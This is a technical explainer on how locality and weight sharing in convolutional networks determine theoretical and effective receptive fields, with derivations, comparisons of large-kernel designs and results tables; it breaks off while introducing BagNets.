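# How Receptive Field Size and Weight Sharing Shape What Convolutional Networks Rely On

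## What do locality and weight sharing mean in a convolutional network?

A convolutional neural network is a neural network used mainly on images, for instance to name the object in a photograph or outline an organ in a medical scan. Like other neural networks, it consists of layers of units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. It usually passes the sum through a non-linear function such as the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples.

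A convolutional network differs from a fully connected one in two constraints, locality and weight sharing. Locality means that each unit takes input only from a small neighbourhood in the layer below. Weight sharing means that a layer uses the same weights at every position of the image. The designer imposes both before training starts. Together they form an architectural prior, or inductive bias, which is a preference for some solutions over others that comes from the network's structure rather than from data. LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) argued in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* that building in constraints from the task can greatly improve a network's ability to generalize, which means to handle examples outside its training data.

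The same constraints also limit which parts of an image can affect a network's decision. Researchers often write that a network "attends to" some part of an image. Here the phrase means only that changing those pixels would change the output. It does not imply an attention mechanism, a type of layer that most convolutional networks lack.

### From a fully connected layer to a convolution

The easiest way to understand a convolutional layer is to start with a less restricted one and take things away. In a fully connected layer, every unit takes input from every unit in the layer below. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) has a tiny example, with four pixels in a row feeding four output units. There are 16 weights, one for each pair of input and output, and they fill a 4 × 4 matrix. Each row holds the weights of one output, with a letter of its own, and the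 subscript gives the pixel:

$$\begin{bmatrix} p_1&p_2&p_3&p_4\\ q_1&q_2&q_3&q_4\\ r_1&r_2&r_3&r_4\\ s_1&s_2&s_3&s_4\end{bmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{bmatrix} p_1&p_2&0&0\\ q_1&q_2&q_3&0\\ 0&r_2&r_3&r_4\\ 0&0&s_3&s_4\end{bmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{bmatrix} b&c&0&0\\ a&b&c&0\\ 0&a&b&c\\ 0&0&a&b\end{bmatrix}$$

The first arrow removes every connection between positions more than one step apart. Ten weights remain, and the layer is now locally connected, meaning it has locality but each position keeps its own weights. The second arrow makes the weights along each diagonal equal, which gives a convolutional layer with only three distinct weights, $a$, $b$ and $c$.

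Removing distant connections assumes that the value at a given position depends mostly on nearby pixels, and that pixels beyond some distance can be ignored. Sharing weights assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A locally connected layer doesn't make this second assumption, because it uses different weights at each position. The same patch of pixels can therefore produce different outputs at positions (5, 2) and (39, 81).

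The savings become very large in two dimensions. Suppose one 32 × 32 map feeds another of the same size, and ignore the edges, where part of a neighbourhood falls outside the map. Each map has 1,024 positions, so a fully connected layer needs 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights. A locally connected layer with a 3 × 3 neighbourhood needs 9 weights for each output, or 9,216 in total. A convolutional layer uses the same 9 weights for every output, so it needs only 9 for a map of any size.

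| | Separate weights at each position | Same weights at every position |
|---|---|---|
| Input from the whole map | 1,048,576 | 3,969 |
| Input from a 3 × 3 neighbourhood | 9,216 | 9 |

The 3,969 in the top right belongs to a layer that shares weights without being local. It has one weight for each possible offset between input and output, and the offsets run from −31 to 31 in both directions, giving 63 × 63 weights. Designers rarely build such a layer, but it shows that the two constraints are independent and can be applied in either order. *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) starts with sharing. For a 1,000 × 1,000 image, sharing alone reduces the count from a trillion weights to about four million, and adding locality reduces it to a few hundred.

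The convolutional layer reuses its nine weights at 1,024 positions, so it performs 9,216 multiplications, as many as the locally connected layer. During training, each shared weight receives corrections from all 1,024 positions, while a weight in the locally connected layer learns only from what appears at its own position.

In practice, a layer works on several maps at once, called channels. A colour image has three, for red, green and blue. With $c$ input channels, $c'$ output channels and a $k \times k$ neighbourhood, a convolutional layer has $k^2cc'$ weights plus $c'$ biases. A layer that maps a colour image to 64 channels with 5 × 5 neighbourhoods therefore has 4,864 parameters. If the input and output maps are 32 × 32, a fully connected layer between them would have over 200 million.

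A convolutional layer is a fully connected layer with most weights fixed at zero and the rest shared across positions, so it cannot compute anything that a fully connected layer could not. These constraints give training a smaller set of solutions to search. Zhang and colleagues write, "All learning depends on imposing inductive bias," and add that if the bias does not match the data, the model may struggle to fit even its training examples.

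### The parts of a convolutional network

The small grid of weights that a layer slides over its input is the kernel, or filter. At each position the layer multiplies the kernel's entries by the input values beneath them and adds up the products. Zhang and colleagues give a 3 × 3 input holding the numbers 0 to 8, row by row, and a 2 × 2 kernel holding 0, 1, 2 and 3. The top-left output is 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19, and the other three are 25, 37 and 43. The resulting grid is a feature map. (Strictly, mathematicians would name this operation cross-correlation, since a true convolution flips the kernel first. Because training finds the kernel anyway, the difference has no effect.)

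A kernel can detect a feature such as an edge. The kernel (1, −1) subtracts each pixel's right-hand neighbour from that pixel, so it gives zero where the two are equal and a non-zero value at a vertical edge. Zhang and colleagues wrote this kernel by hand, then trained a random kernel on one image and its edge map. After ten training steps, the trained kernel was (1.05, −0.92), close to the handwritten one.

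Several further choices determine how a kernel moves and what happens to its output. The stride is the distance between two successive positions of the kernel, so a stride of 2 halves the resolution. Padding is a border of extra values, usually zeros, around the input. Without it every layer trims the map: ten layers of 5 × 5 kernels shrink a 240-pixel image to 200 pixels. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, give the general rule for an input of width $i$, a kernel of width $k$, stride $s$ and padding $p$ on each side:

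$$o = \left\lfloor \frac{i + 2p - k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1$$

An input 5 pixels wide, with a 3-wide kernel, a stride of 2 and one pixel of padding on each side, gives an output of width 3. Dilation leaves gaps between the kernel's entries. With dilation $d$, a kernel of width $k$ spans $k + (k-1)(d-1)$ pixels, so a 3 × 3 kernel with dilation 2 covers a 5 × 5 area with the same nine weights. Larger kernels, dilation and added layers all widen a unit's receptive field, the area of the image that can affect it.

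Pooling summarizes small windows of a feature map without any weights. Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each window, and average pooling takes the mean. Global average pooling averages the last feature map over every position, which leaves one number per channel. In many classifiers, a final layer turns those numbers into one logit per class. A logit is a class's score before the network converts scores into probabilities. A skip connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output, so the block computes $x + F(x)$ instead of $F(x)$ and later layers receive the earlier values directly.

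### Equivariance and invariance

Weight sharing gives a convolutional layer a symmetry. Write $T$ for the operation of shifting an image by some number of pixels. A layer $f$ has translation equivariance if shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, and translation invariance if shifting the input leaves the output unchanged:

$$f(Tx) = T f(x) \quad \text{(equivariance)} \qquad\qquad f(Tx) = f(x) \quad \text{(invariance)}$$

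Applying the kernel (1, −1) and then a ReLU to the row of pixels 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 gives 0 0 1 0 0 0. If the bright pixel moves two places to the right, the output becomes 0 0 0 0 1 0. The response moves with the pixel, a property called equivariance. Global average pooling then gives 1/6 in both cases, so the pooled value is invariant to the shift.

Cohen and Welling (2016) give a general proof of equivariance in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*. For translation in one dimension, the output at position $i$ is $h(i) = \sum_a w(a)\,x(i+a)$. If the input shifts by $t$ to become $x(i-t)$, the output becomes $\sum_a w(a)\,x(i-t+a)$, which equals $h(i-t)$. This works only because the weights $w$ do not depend on $i$. The proof does not use locality, so a locally connected layer, which does not share weights across positions, has no such guarantee. Cohen and Welling also explain why a network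 should not become invariant too early: once features no longer carry their positions, later layers cannot detect whether the features are arranged correctly. Some authors use "equivariance" and "invariance" loosely. Zhang and colleagues, for example, introduce the equivariance of a convolutional layer as "translation invariance".

The guarantee covers only shifts by whole pixels, as McGreivy and Hakim (2022) point out in *Convolutional layers are equivariant to discrete shifts but not continuous translations*. It also fails near the edges of the image, where padding can give the network information about position. A stride greater than 1 weakens it further. In the example above, a stride of 2 keeps only the first, third and fifth outputs, which are 0 1 0. If the bright pixel moves one place, those outputs become 0 0 0 and the detection is lost. If it moves two places, they become 0 0 1,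 so the detection has moved one place, as it should.

Pooling over small windows helps with some small shifts but not others. Dumoulin and Visin write that pooling provides invariance to small translations, whereas *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) emphasizes that pooling does not guarantee the invariance a classifier needs. Both statements are true of a 2-wide max-pooling window. Moving a bright value from the window's first pixel to its second leaves the output unchanged, but moving it one more pixel puts it in the next window and changes the output. Exact invariance requires summing or averaging over all positions, as global average pooling does.

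### Self-attention as the contrast case

A transformer, in vision, is a network that splits an image into patches and lets every patch draw on every other through self-attention. The layer computes three vectors from each patch $i$: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The output for patch $i$ is a weighted sum of all the values,

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

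where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. In a convolution, the weight on a neighbour depends only on its offset and is zero outside the kernel. In self-attention the weight $a_{ij}$ depends on the contents of the patches, and it can be large for a patch on the far side of the image in the very first layer. Self-attention therefore gives up locality. It does keep a form of sharing, because the same learned matrices produce the queries, keys and values for all patches. By itself it has no record of where each patch lies, so designers normally add a code for position.

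### Attribution maps

An attribution method scores each pixel or region by how much it contributed to an output, producing an attribution map or heat map. The simplest is the input gradient, the derivative of a class's logit with respect to each pixel. A large value means a tiny change in that pixel would change the logit a lot. Occlusion measures a region's effect more directly by covering a small square of the image with grey, running the network again, recording how far the logit falls, and repeating this with the square in every position. Grad-CAM usually starts from the last convolutional layer. For each channel $k$ of that layer, with feature map $A^k$, it averages the gradient of the logit over all positions to get a weight $\alpha_k$, and then computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$. The resulting map is as coarse as the layer, often 7 × 7, and software enlarges it to the size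 of the image. All three methods pass through the network's own layers, so the architecture can shape a heat map independently of what the network learned.

### Where the two constraints came from

The term "receptive field" comes from physiology. According to *A computational theory of visual receptive fields*, Charles Sherrington used it for the area of the body's surface where a stimulus could cause a reflex, and Hartline extended it to light on the retina. From 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published studies of single cells in the visual cortex. They described simple cells, which respond to an edge at a particular angle in a small region of the visual field, and complex cells, which are much less sensitive to the edge's exact position.

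Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, built a network on this model and simulated it on a computer. Its S-cells, modelled on simple cells, detect features. Its C-cells, modelled on complex cells, respond if at least one of a group of neighbouring S-cells does, so they tolerate small shifts. Fukushima arranged the S-cells in planes and assumed weight sharing, meaning that all cells in a plane have the same input weights at shifted positions. The training rule used no labels and kept the weights shared. For each pattern shown, it picked at most one strongly responding S-cell from each plane, strengthened that cell's connections, and made the same changes to every other cell in the plane. Fukushima conceded that nobody knew whether real nervous systems follow such a rule.

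Yann LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Labs supplied the training method that later networks kept. This method, backpropagation, works out how much each weight contributed to the output error and adjusts all the weights accordingly. In earlier work on digits, the first few layers had hand-chosen weights. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, the connections were all "adaptive, although heavily constrained", from a 16 × 16 image up to ten output units, one for each digit. The group's 1989 zip code network was also a single trained system that took the image of a character and classified it. In *Convolutional Networks for Images, Speech, and Time-Series*, LeCun and Bengio later described the design as a combination of local receptive fields, shared weights and, sometimes, subsampling. They traced local connections back to the Perceptron, a learning machine of the early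 1960s, and gave the purpose of the combination as "some degree of shift and distortion invariance".

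## How much of the image can one unit depend on, and how much does it use?

Locality limits how much of the image a unit can depend on, but the limit grows with depth. With 3 × 3 kernels, a unit in the first layer depends on 3 × 3 pixels. A unit in the second layer takes input from nine first-layer units, whose patches together cover 5 × 5 pixels, and a unit in the third layer depends on 7 × 7. The theoretical receptive field of a unit is the set of all input pixels that can affect it, and the effective receptive field is the part of that set whose influence is not negligible. Kernel sizes and strides determine the theoretical field before training, but the effective field has to be measured. In deep networks with small kernels, it is usually much smaller than the theoretical field.

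### The theoretical receptive field

If layer $l$ has kernel width $k_l$ and stride $s_l$, the theoretical receptive field of a unit in layer $L$ has a width, in pixels, of

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

The product of the strides of all layers before layer $l$ is the distance in pixels between neighbouring values in that layer's input. A kernel of width $k_l$ spans $k_l - 1$ of these distances. Pooling layers count like convolutions. Dilation multiplies $k_l - 1$ by the dilation factor, and a 1 × 1 kernel does not enlarge the receptive field.

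The first layers of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier with skip connections, show how the receptive field grows. The network starts with a 7 × 7 convolution with stride 2, followed by 3 × 3 max-pooling with stride 2. The next layer wider than 1 × 1 is a 3 × 3 convolution with stride 1. The first convolution adds 6 × 1 pixels to the receptive field, the pooling adds 2 × 2 and the 3 × 3 convolution adds 2 × 4, so $r = 1 + 6 + 4 + 8 = 19$. Later layers add more because the strides multiply. Near the end of the network, neighbouring values lie 32 input pixels apart, so one 3 × 3 kernel adds 64 pixels.

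*Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) lists a receptive field of 427 pixels at the last convolutional layer for the version in the torchvision software library. That is nearly twice the width of a standard input image, which is 224 pixels. The last map has 7 × 7 units, and the middle unit's field covers the whole image and extends past its edges. The top-left unit's field is centered on the image's top-left pixel and reaches 213 pixels to the right and down, so it misses the last ten columns and rows.

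No change to those columns and rows can alter that unit's output, whatever weights the network has learned. Locality guarantees this, so the theoretical field is worth computing even though the unit may not use most of it. Some designs include a layer partway up the network that averages over the whole map, which removes the limit for every layer above it. Even without such a layer, the logits of ResNet-50 depend on every pixel, because global average pooling combines all 49 units.

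A unit's receptive field has a fixed width in pixels, as *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) points out, so it covers a smaller fraction of the image as resolution rises. In an image 1,024 pixels wide, ResNet-50's 427-pixel field spans 42% of the width.

### Why influence concentrates in the middle

The formula gives the extent of the receptive field but not how influence is distributed inside it. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) derived that distribution in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* by following gradients back through the layers. They measured a pixel's influence by the input gradient, taking the derivative of the unit's output instead of a logit.

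In a simple case, the input is a single row of pixels and the network has $n$ layers with kernel width $k$, stride 1, no non-linear functions and every weight equal to 1. By the chain rule, the derivative of a unit's output with respect to a pixel is a sum with one term for each path from the pixel to the unit, and each term is the product of the weights along that path. Since all the weights are 1, the derivative is the number of paths.

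With $k = 2$, a path moves sideways by zero or one position at each layer. To reach the pixel $t$ places from the edge of the field, it must move sideways in $t$ of the $n$ layers. There are $\binom{n}{t}$ ways to choose those layers, so the influences are binomial coefficients. With four layers, the five pixels in the field receive 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 of the 16 paths.

For wider kernels, a path moves by 0, 1, … or $k-1$ positions at each layer, and the number of paths to pixel $t$ is the coefficient of $z^t$ in $(1 + z + \dots + z^{k-1})^n$. Two layers with $k = 3$ give path counts of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. Dividing a pixel's count by the total number of paths, $k^n$, gives its share, which equals the probability that $n$ integers drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to $k-1$ add up to $t$.

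A single draw has variance $(k^2-1)/12$, and the variances of independent draws add. According to the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent draws approximately follows a normal distribution, or Gaussian. The influence of the pixels therefore falls off from the centre in a bell curve with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

In two dimensions a kernel of ones is the product of a horizontal and a vertical one, so the influence forms a two-dimensional bell.

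The theoretical width $1 + n(k-1)$ grows linearly with the number of layers, while $\sigma$ grows only with the square root of that number. The fraction of the field that a unit uses therefore shrinks as the network gets deeper. A bell curve has no natural edge, so the last column of the table follows the convention of Luo and colleagues, who put the boundary at two standard deviations from the centre.

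| Stack of layers | Theoretical width | Standard deviation | Two standard deviations each way, as a share of the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 layers, 3 × 3 | 41 | 3.7 | 36% |
| 80 layers, 3 × 3 | 161 | 7.3 | 18% |
| 15 layers, 3 × 3 | 31 | 3.2 | 41% |
| 1 layer, 31 × 31 | 31 | 8.9 | all of it |

In the 20-layer stack, the middle pixel of a row has about 11% of the paths. The outermost pixel has only one of the $3^{20}$ (about 3.5 billion) paths, so it has practically no influence even though it lies inside the theoretical receptive field.

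The last two rows of the table have the same theoretical receptive field but very different effective receptive fields. A single 31 × 31 kernel with equal weights gives every pixel in its window the same influence, whereas fifteen 3 × 3 layers concentrate most of the influence near the center. Matching the large kernel's standard deviation would take 120 layers of 3 × 3, which would have a theoretical receptive field 241 pixels wide.

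Real kernels are not all ones, but the same argument works if the weights are positive and sum to 1, with the weights as the probabilities of the draws. Untrained networks usually have random weights with mean zero, so the average gradient is zero everywhere. The variance of the gradient at one position is a constant times the sum of the variances at the $k \times k$ positions above it. This is again a convolution with a kernel of ones, so the variance has the same bell shape as the path count. The typical size of a gradient is the square root of its variance, so its bell is about 1.4 times as wide.

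### Strides, shortcuts and training

Luo and colleagues checked the prediction on artificial networks. They set the gradient to 1 at the centre of the output map and 0 everywhere else, then propagated it back to the input. Without non-linear functions, the resulting maps were bell-shaped whether the weights were equal or random. With ReLU, the maps were slightly less regular, because a ReLU outputs zero for about half its inputs, and no gradient reaches the input if the central output is zero. Averaging over 100 runs, each with new weights and inputs, smoothed out most of the irregularity.

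On logarithmic axes, the width of the effective field rose with depth at a slope of 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5, and its share of the theoretical width fell at a slope of −0.43. The effective field here includes every pixel with more than 4.55% of the central pixel's value. The paper describes this threshold as two standard deviations, but on an exact bell curve it lies about 2.5 standard deviations out. The choice of threshold affects the reported widths but not the slopes.

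They then changed three layers of a 15-layer network, first to stride-2 convolutions and then to convolutions with dilations of 2, 4 and 8. Both changes greatly widened the effective field. In the path count, if a kernel's neighbouring inputs lie $d$ pixels apart, each sideways step is $d$ times as long and contributes $d^2$ times as much variance. For the dilated network, with equal weights, the standard deviation rises from 3.2 to 8.0 pixels, while the theoretical width rises only from 31 to 53. Its field was rectangular instead of bell-shaped, which is consistent with this, because a few very long steps dominate the sum and make the central limit theorem's Gaussian approximation poor.

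Luo and colleagues found that skip connections make the effective receptive field smaller. The gradient doesn't spread sideways when it passes through a shortcut. If each block has one 3 × 3 convolution and passes half of the gradient through its shortcut, the variance each block adds to the spread is halved, and the standard deviation falls by a factor of about 1.4.

Training widened the effective receptive field in both networks tested. One was a ResNet with 17 blocks and no downsampling, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes. Its theoretical field was 74 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the image. Its effective field grew significantly during training but still did not fill the image. The other network labelled each part of a street scene from the CamVid dataset as road, car, building and so on. Its theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, and its effective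 field grew from about 100 pixels across to about 150.

Since the field starts out small, Luo and colleagues also tried initial weights that were smaller at the centre of each kernel and larger at the edges. This sped up training by 30% in a few runs on CIFAR-10, but not consistently. The field also stays bell-shaped with these weights, so they thought changing the architecture was more promising.

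### How well the bell curve fits trained networks

The derivation is best justified for networks with random weights. A ReLU blocks the gradient wherever its input is negative, so the set of open paths depends on the image. Luo and colleagues assume that this pattern is independent of the weights, which reduces each ReLU layer to a constant factor. This is reasonable before training, but training fits the weights and activations to each other, so the assumption no longer has the same justification. They also assume that weights have the same distribution in every layer, and they leave the direct analysis of negative weights to later work.

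Kim and colleagues took ResNets trained on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and computed the gradient of the central unit of the last 7 × 7 map for photographs of birds. They averaged the gradients over images and fitted a bell curve to the result. The fourth column of the table applies the path count to each network's main branch, as if all weights were equal and there were no shortcuts.

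| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Theoretical width | Standard deviation from path count | Standard deviation measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 435 | 54 | 77 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 899 | 77 | 96 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 427 | 51 | 65 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4% | 971 | 74 | 60 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 1,451 | 89 | 61 |

The path count gives the right order of magnitude. It also explains why ResNet-34 has a wider receptive field than the deeper ResNet-50, since each ResNet-34 block contains two 3 × 3 convolutions and each ResNet-50 block contains one. But the path count predicts that the field widens from 51 pixels in ResNet-50 to 89 in ResNet-152, while the measured width stays at about 60. The most likely reason is that shortcuts let the gradient bypass most of the added layers.

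A unit at the top of ResNet-50 gives most weight to the middle of its field, but it still responds to much of the rest of a 224-pixel image. With a standard deviation of 65 pixels, two standard deviations each way span 260 pixels, more than the width of the image. The effective field is a small fraction of the theoretical width, but much of that width lies outside the image.

Neither the theoretical nor the effective field's size predicted accuracy. A version of ResNet-50 with twice as many channels in its 3 × 3 layers has the same theoretical field width as the standard version, 427 pixels, and its effective field has a measured standard deviation of 58. It reaches 78.5% accuracy, slightly more than ResNet-152. ResNet-34 had the widest effective field of all the networks tested and the second-lowest accuracy.

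The fits were good but not perfect because of the network's architecture. When a 3 × 3 kernel moves with stride 2, neighbouring windows overlap by one pixel, so every second pixel feeds two windows and the others only one. Over several layers, this creates a checkerboard of pixels with strong and weak influence. Kim and colleagues removed the pattern by padding the kernels to an even width and retraining them, which slightly lowered accuracy on an ordinary classification task.

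Averaging gradients over images hides some of what happens in individual ones. A unit that depends on distant pixels in one image out of twenty will look local on average. The gradient for one image is also sparse and has both signs, so positive and negative values would cancel in a plain average. Kim and colleagues therefore set negative values to zero before averaging. Other researchers average squares or absolute values, and each choice gives a somewhat different width. A gradient also describes only tiny changes, so covering a whole object near the edge of the field could change the output by more than the gradient suggests. Such a change is unlikely when the object lies outside the effective field, but it is impossible only outside the theoretical field.

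In *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series*, Mohseni, Duffield and Wong (2026) separated the architecture's effect on the receptive field from that of training. Their networks predict a function's value at new points from scattered observations on a line from −3 to 3. For each network, they computed the share of the squared gradient that came from observations within a distance of 1 from the prediction. Before training, this share was almost the same for random observations as for observations from the task, so the architecture alone had set the receptive field.

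After training, a standard convolutional network still drew almost all of its gradient from within that distance on all three tasks. For two networks whose kernels spanned the whole line, the share of gradient from within that distance rose from 25–29% before training to 44–96% after, depending on the task, and was highest where distant observations carried little information. Training therefore narrowed their effective receptive fields, whereas Luo and colleagues found that it widened those of image networks. Another network, whose layers link every point to every other, also stayed mostly local after training.

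Some papers call the theoretical receptive field the "effective receptive field". In *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, Le and Borji (2017) define the effective receptive field as the area of the original image that can possibly influence a neuron, and use "receptive field" for the region of the previous layer. They note that researchers confuse the two terms. *IDSD* (2026), on separating mixed signals, and *UCAN* (2026), on sharpening low-resolution images, both still use "effective receptive field" for a width calculated from kernel sizes. A width calculated only from kernel sizes, strides and dilation is theoretical, even if a paper calls it effective.

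### Do large kernels widen the region a unit uses?

In the path count, $\sigma$ grows in proportion to kernel width but only with the square root of depth, so a few large kernels should enlarge the effective field more than many small ones. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument and introduces RepLKNet, a network based on it. To limit the added weights and computation, RepLKNet uses depthwise convolutions, which apply a separate kernel to each channel, and mixes channels only in 1 × 1 layers. Increasing the kernel widths in its four stages from 3 throughout to 31, 29, 27 and 13 added only 10.4% more weights.

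In one comparison of effective receptive fields, researchers enlarged 50 ImageNet photographs to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels and computed the gradient of the central unit in the last feature map with respect to the input pixels. They then found the smallest central area of the image that accounted for a given share of the total contribution to that unit.

| Network | Kernel width in most layers | Area holding 50% of the contribution | Area holding 99% |
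|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 3 | 3.2% of the image | 22.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 3 | 3.9% | 34.4% |
| RepLKNet-13 | 13 | 30.2% | 96.3% |
| RepLKNet-31 | 27 | 43.2% | 98.6% |

Large kernels widened the region substantially, while fifty extra ResNet layers barely changed it. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because Ding and colleagues took logarithms of the contributions before adding them up. This can inflate the share of faint outer pixels by an amount that depends on how large a network's gradients are, but it can't easily explain a gap as wide as the one between 3.9% and 30.2%.

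The effect on accuracy was much smaller. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 82.11% with kernels of width 3 to 82.73% with width 7 and 83.02% with width 13. Increasing the width to 31 added another 0.05 points. The gain was larger for segmentation on ADE20K, where a network must label every pixel of a scene. The overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 46.05% with width 3 to 49.17% with width 31.

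Map size may explain part of the difference. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove in *WBMM* that on a map of width $W$, widening a kernel beyond $2W - 1$ has no further effect, because the extra weights only meet padding. For a 224-pixel image, RepLKNet's maps are 14 values wide in the third stage and 7 in the last, so the limits are 27 and 13. RepLKNet-31 already uses kernels of those widths, so in those stages every position draws on every other. Segmentation images are larger, so wider kernels can still have an effect. Ding and colleagues point instead to segmentation's greater need for context and to large-kernel networks' stronger preference for shape over texture.

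Their other experiments show that reach is not enough by itself. In MobileNet V2, a small network for mobile devices, widening the kernels from 3 to 13 raised accuracy from 71.76% to 72.53%. Without the shortcuts, the same change cut accuracy from 68.67% to 53.98%. Training a small 3 × 3 kernel alongside each large one, then merging the two, brought the 13 × 13 version up to 73.24%. Dilated 3 × 3 kernels spanning the same 13 pixels, which have far fewer weights and skip most of the pixels in between, reached only 51.21%. Together, these results indicate that the network needs fine detail near the centre as well as distant context. The trained 13 × 13 kernels also had their largest weights in the middle, so the equal-weight figure of 8.9 pixels for a 31 × 31 kernel probably overstates the spread of a trained kernel's influence.

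The position of a large kernel in the network also affects the effective receptive field. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Receptive Field Ordering Matters for Infrared Small Target Detection*, inserted the same large-kernel modules at different points of one network and obtained markedly different effective fields with the same number of weights. They attribute this to the non-linear functions between the layers. In a network with downsampling, position would matter even without these functions, because a kernel spans more input pixels when more strided layers precede it.

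Designers have since used larger kernels, 51 × 51 in the SLaK network and 101 × 101 in PeLK, but the best results of 2025 came from moderate sizes. Wang and Xi (2025) combined kernels of width 7, 9 and 11 in each block of *UniConvNet* and compared it with earlier networks of about 30 million weights on 224-pixel ImageNet images.

| Network | Largest kernel | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 7 × 7 | 82.1% |
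| SLaK-T | 51 × 51 | 82.5% |
| UniRepLKNet-T | 13 × 13 | 83.2% |
| InternImage-T | 3 × 3, with movable sampling points | 83.5% |
| UniConvNet-T | 11 × 11 | 84.2% |

The largest version of UniConvNet, trained first on a bigger dataset and then on 384-pixel images, reached 88.4%, against 86.6% for a large RepLKNet.

Wang and Xi also mapped the effective fields, averaged over 1,000 images, but published only pictures, without numbers. By their reading, RepLKNet-31B has a wider field than UniConvNet-B but lower accuracy, 83.5% against 85.0%. They conclude that a smooth decline of influence from the centre outwards matters more than the width of the field, and that very large kernels disturb this decline. The comparison between whole networks cannot settle this, since UniConvNet also contains the movable-sampling layers of InternImage. Their controlled test is better evidence. In one mid-sized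 UniConvNet, kernels of 27, 29 and 31 gave 81.8% accuracy, while kernels of 7, 9 and 11 gave 82.7% with almost the same number of weights. Differences among moderate sizes were slight and inconsistent. Kernels of 9, 11 and 13 did better than 7, 9 and 11 in one version of the network and worse in two others.

Widening kernels beyond a moderate size also brought little gain in *ReGLA* (2026), a network that combines convolution with a form of attention. With 9 × 9 kernels in the early stages it reached 80.49% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80.44% for 7 × 7 kernels. Wider kernels are also slower. Song and colleagues found that widening the kernel of a standard depthwise convolution from 5 to 13 cut its speed by 71 to 78%, and widening it to 27 cut it by 92 to 94%. These convolutions need little arithmetic, but the hardware must fetch each kernel's inputs from scattered places in memory.

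Their alternative divides the map into separate windows of up to 14 × 14 values and combines every value in a window with every other, using weights that depend only on the offset between them. Networks using it trained 1.31 to 1.88 times as fast as comparable large-kernel networks, with similar or better accuracy. The windows are fixed in place, so the layer is equivariant only to shifts by whole windows, and part of the speed comes from this reduced weight sharing. Ordinary 3 × 3 convolutions between the blocks carry information across the window borders.

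The task can further limit how much of the image a unit uses. *Investigating the Visual Cues of CNNs for Vascular Segmentation* (2026) examines U-Nets that trace blood vessels in microscope images and photographs of the retina. A U-Net shrinks an image and then enlarges it to label each pixel. Wider kernels improved the tracing only up to an average width of about 3. Beyond that, the effective field also largely stopped growing, although the theoretical field left room for it to grow. Blood vessels are thin, so distant pixels probably help little in deciding whether a given pixel belongs to one.

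## How well can a network classify from small patches alone?

Gradients show how much of an image a trained unit uses. A more direct test of how much it needs is to build a network that cannot combine distant parts of an image and measure how much accuracy it loses. Brendel and Bethge (2019) ran this test in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, with a family of networks called BagNets. A BagNet adds up evidence from small squares across the whole image, ignoring where each one lies. The squares are at most 33 pixels wide, about 2% of the area of a standard image. BagNets lost so little accuracy that Brendel and Bethge suspected that ordinary networks work in much the same way.

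### A network with an exact heat map

The name comes from bag-of-words models, which describe a document by how often each word occurs and ignore word order. Before deep learning, many of the best image classifiers did the same with a vocabulary of small visual features, ignoring how the features were arranged.

A BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which 1 × 1 convolutions replace most of the 3 × 3 ones, so the receptive field stops growing early. BagNet-33 keeps only five 3 × 3 convolutions. Given the network's strides, these widen the receptive field from 1 pixel by 2, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels, to 33. Replacing the last of the five with a 1 × 1 convolution gives BagNet-17, and replacing the last two gives BagNet-9. These are theoretical receptive fields, so the limit holds whatever the network learns.

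For each patch $i$, the network computes a vector $f_i$ of 2,048 numbers. A linear classifier with weights $w_c$ and bias $b_c$ turns this vector into evidence for class $c$, and the average of the evidence over all $N$ patches is the logit. The classifier and the average are both linear, so their order does not matter:

$$\ell_c = w_c \cdot \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\right) + b_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(w_c \cdot f_i + b_c\right)$$

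Each term in the right-hand sum is the evidence from one patch, and a map of these terms is the heat map for class $c$. If an image had only four patches, with evidence of 9, 1, 0 and −2, the logit would be their average, 2. The patches would contribute 2.25, 0.25, 0 and −0.5, which add up exactly to the logit. A BagNet calculates its logit from these contributions, whereas an attribution method estimates them after the fact.

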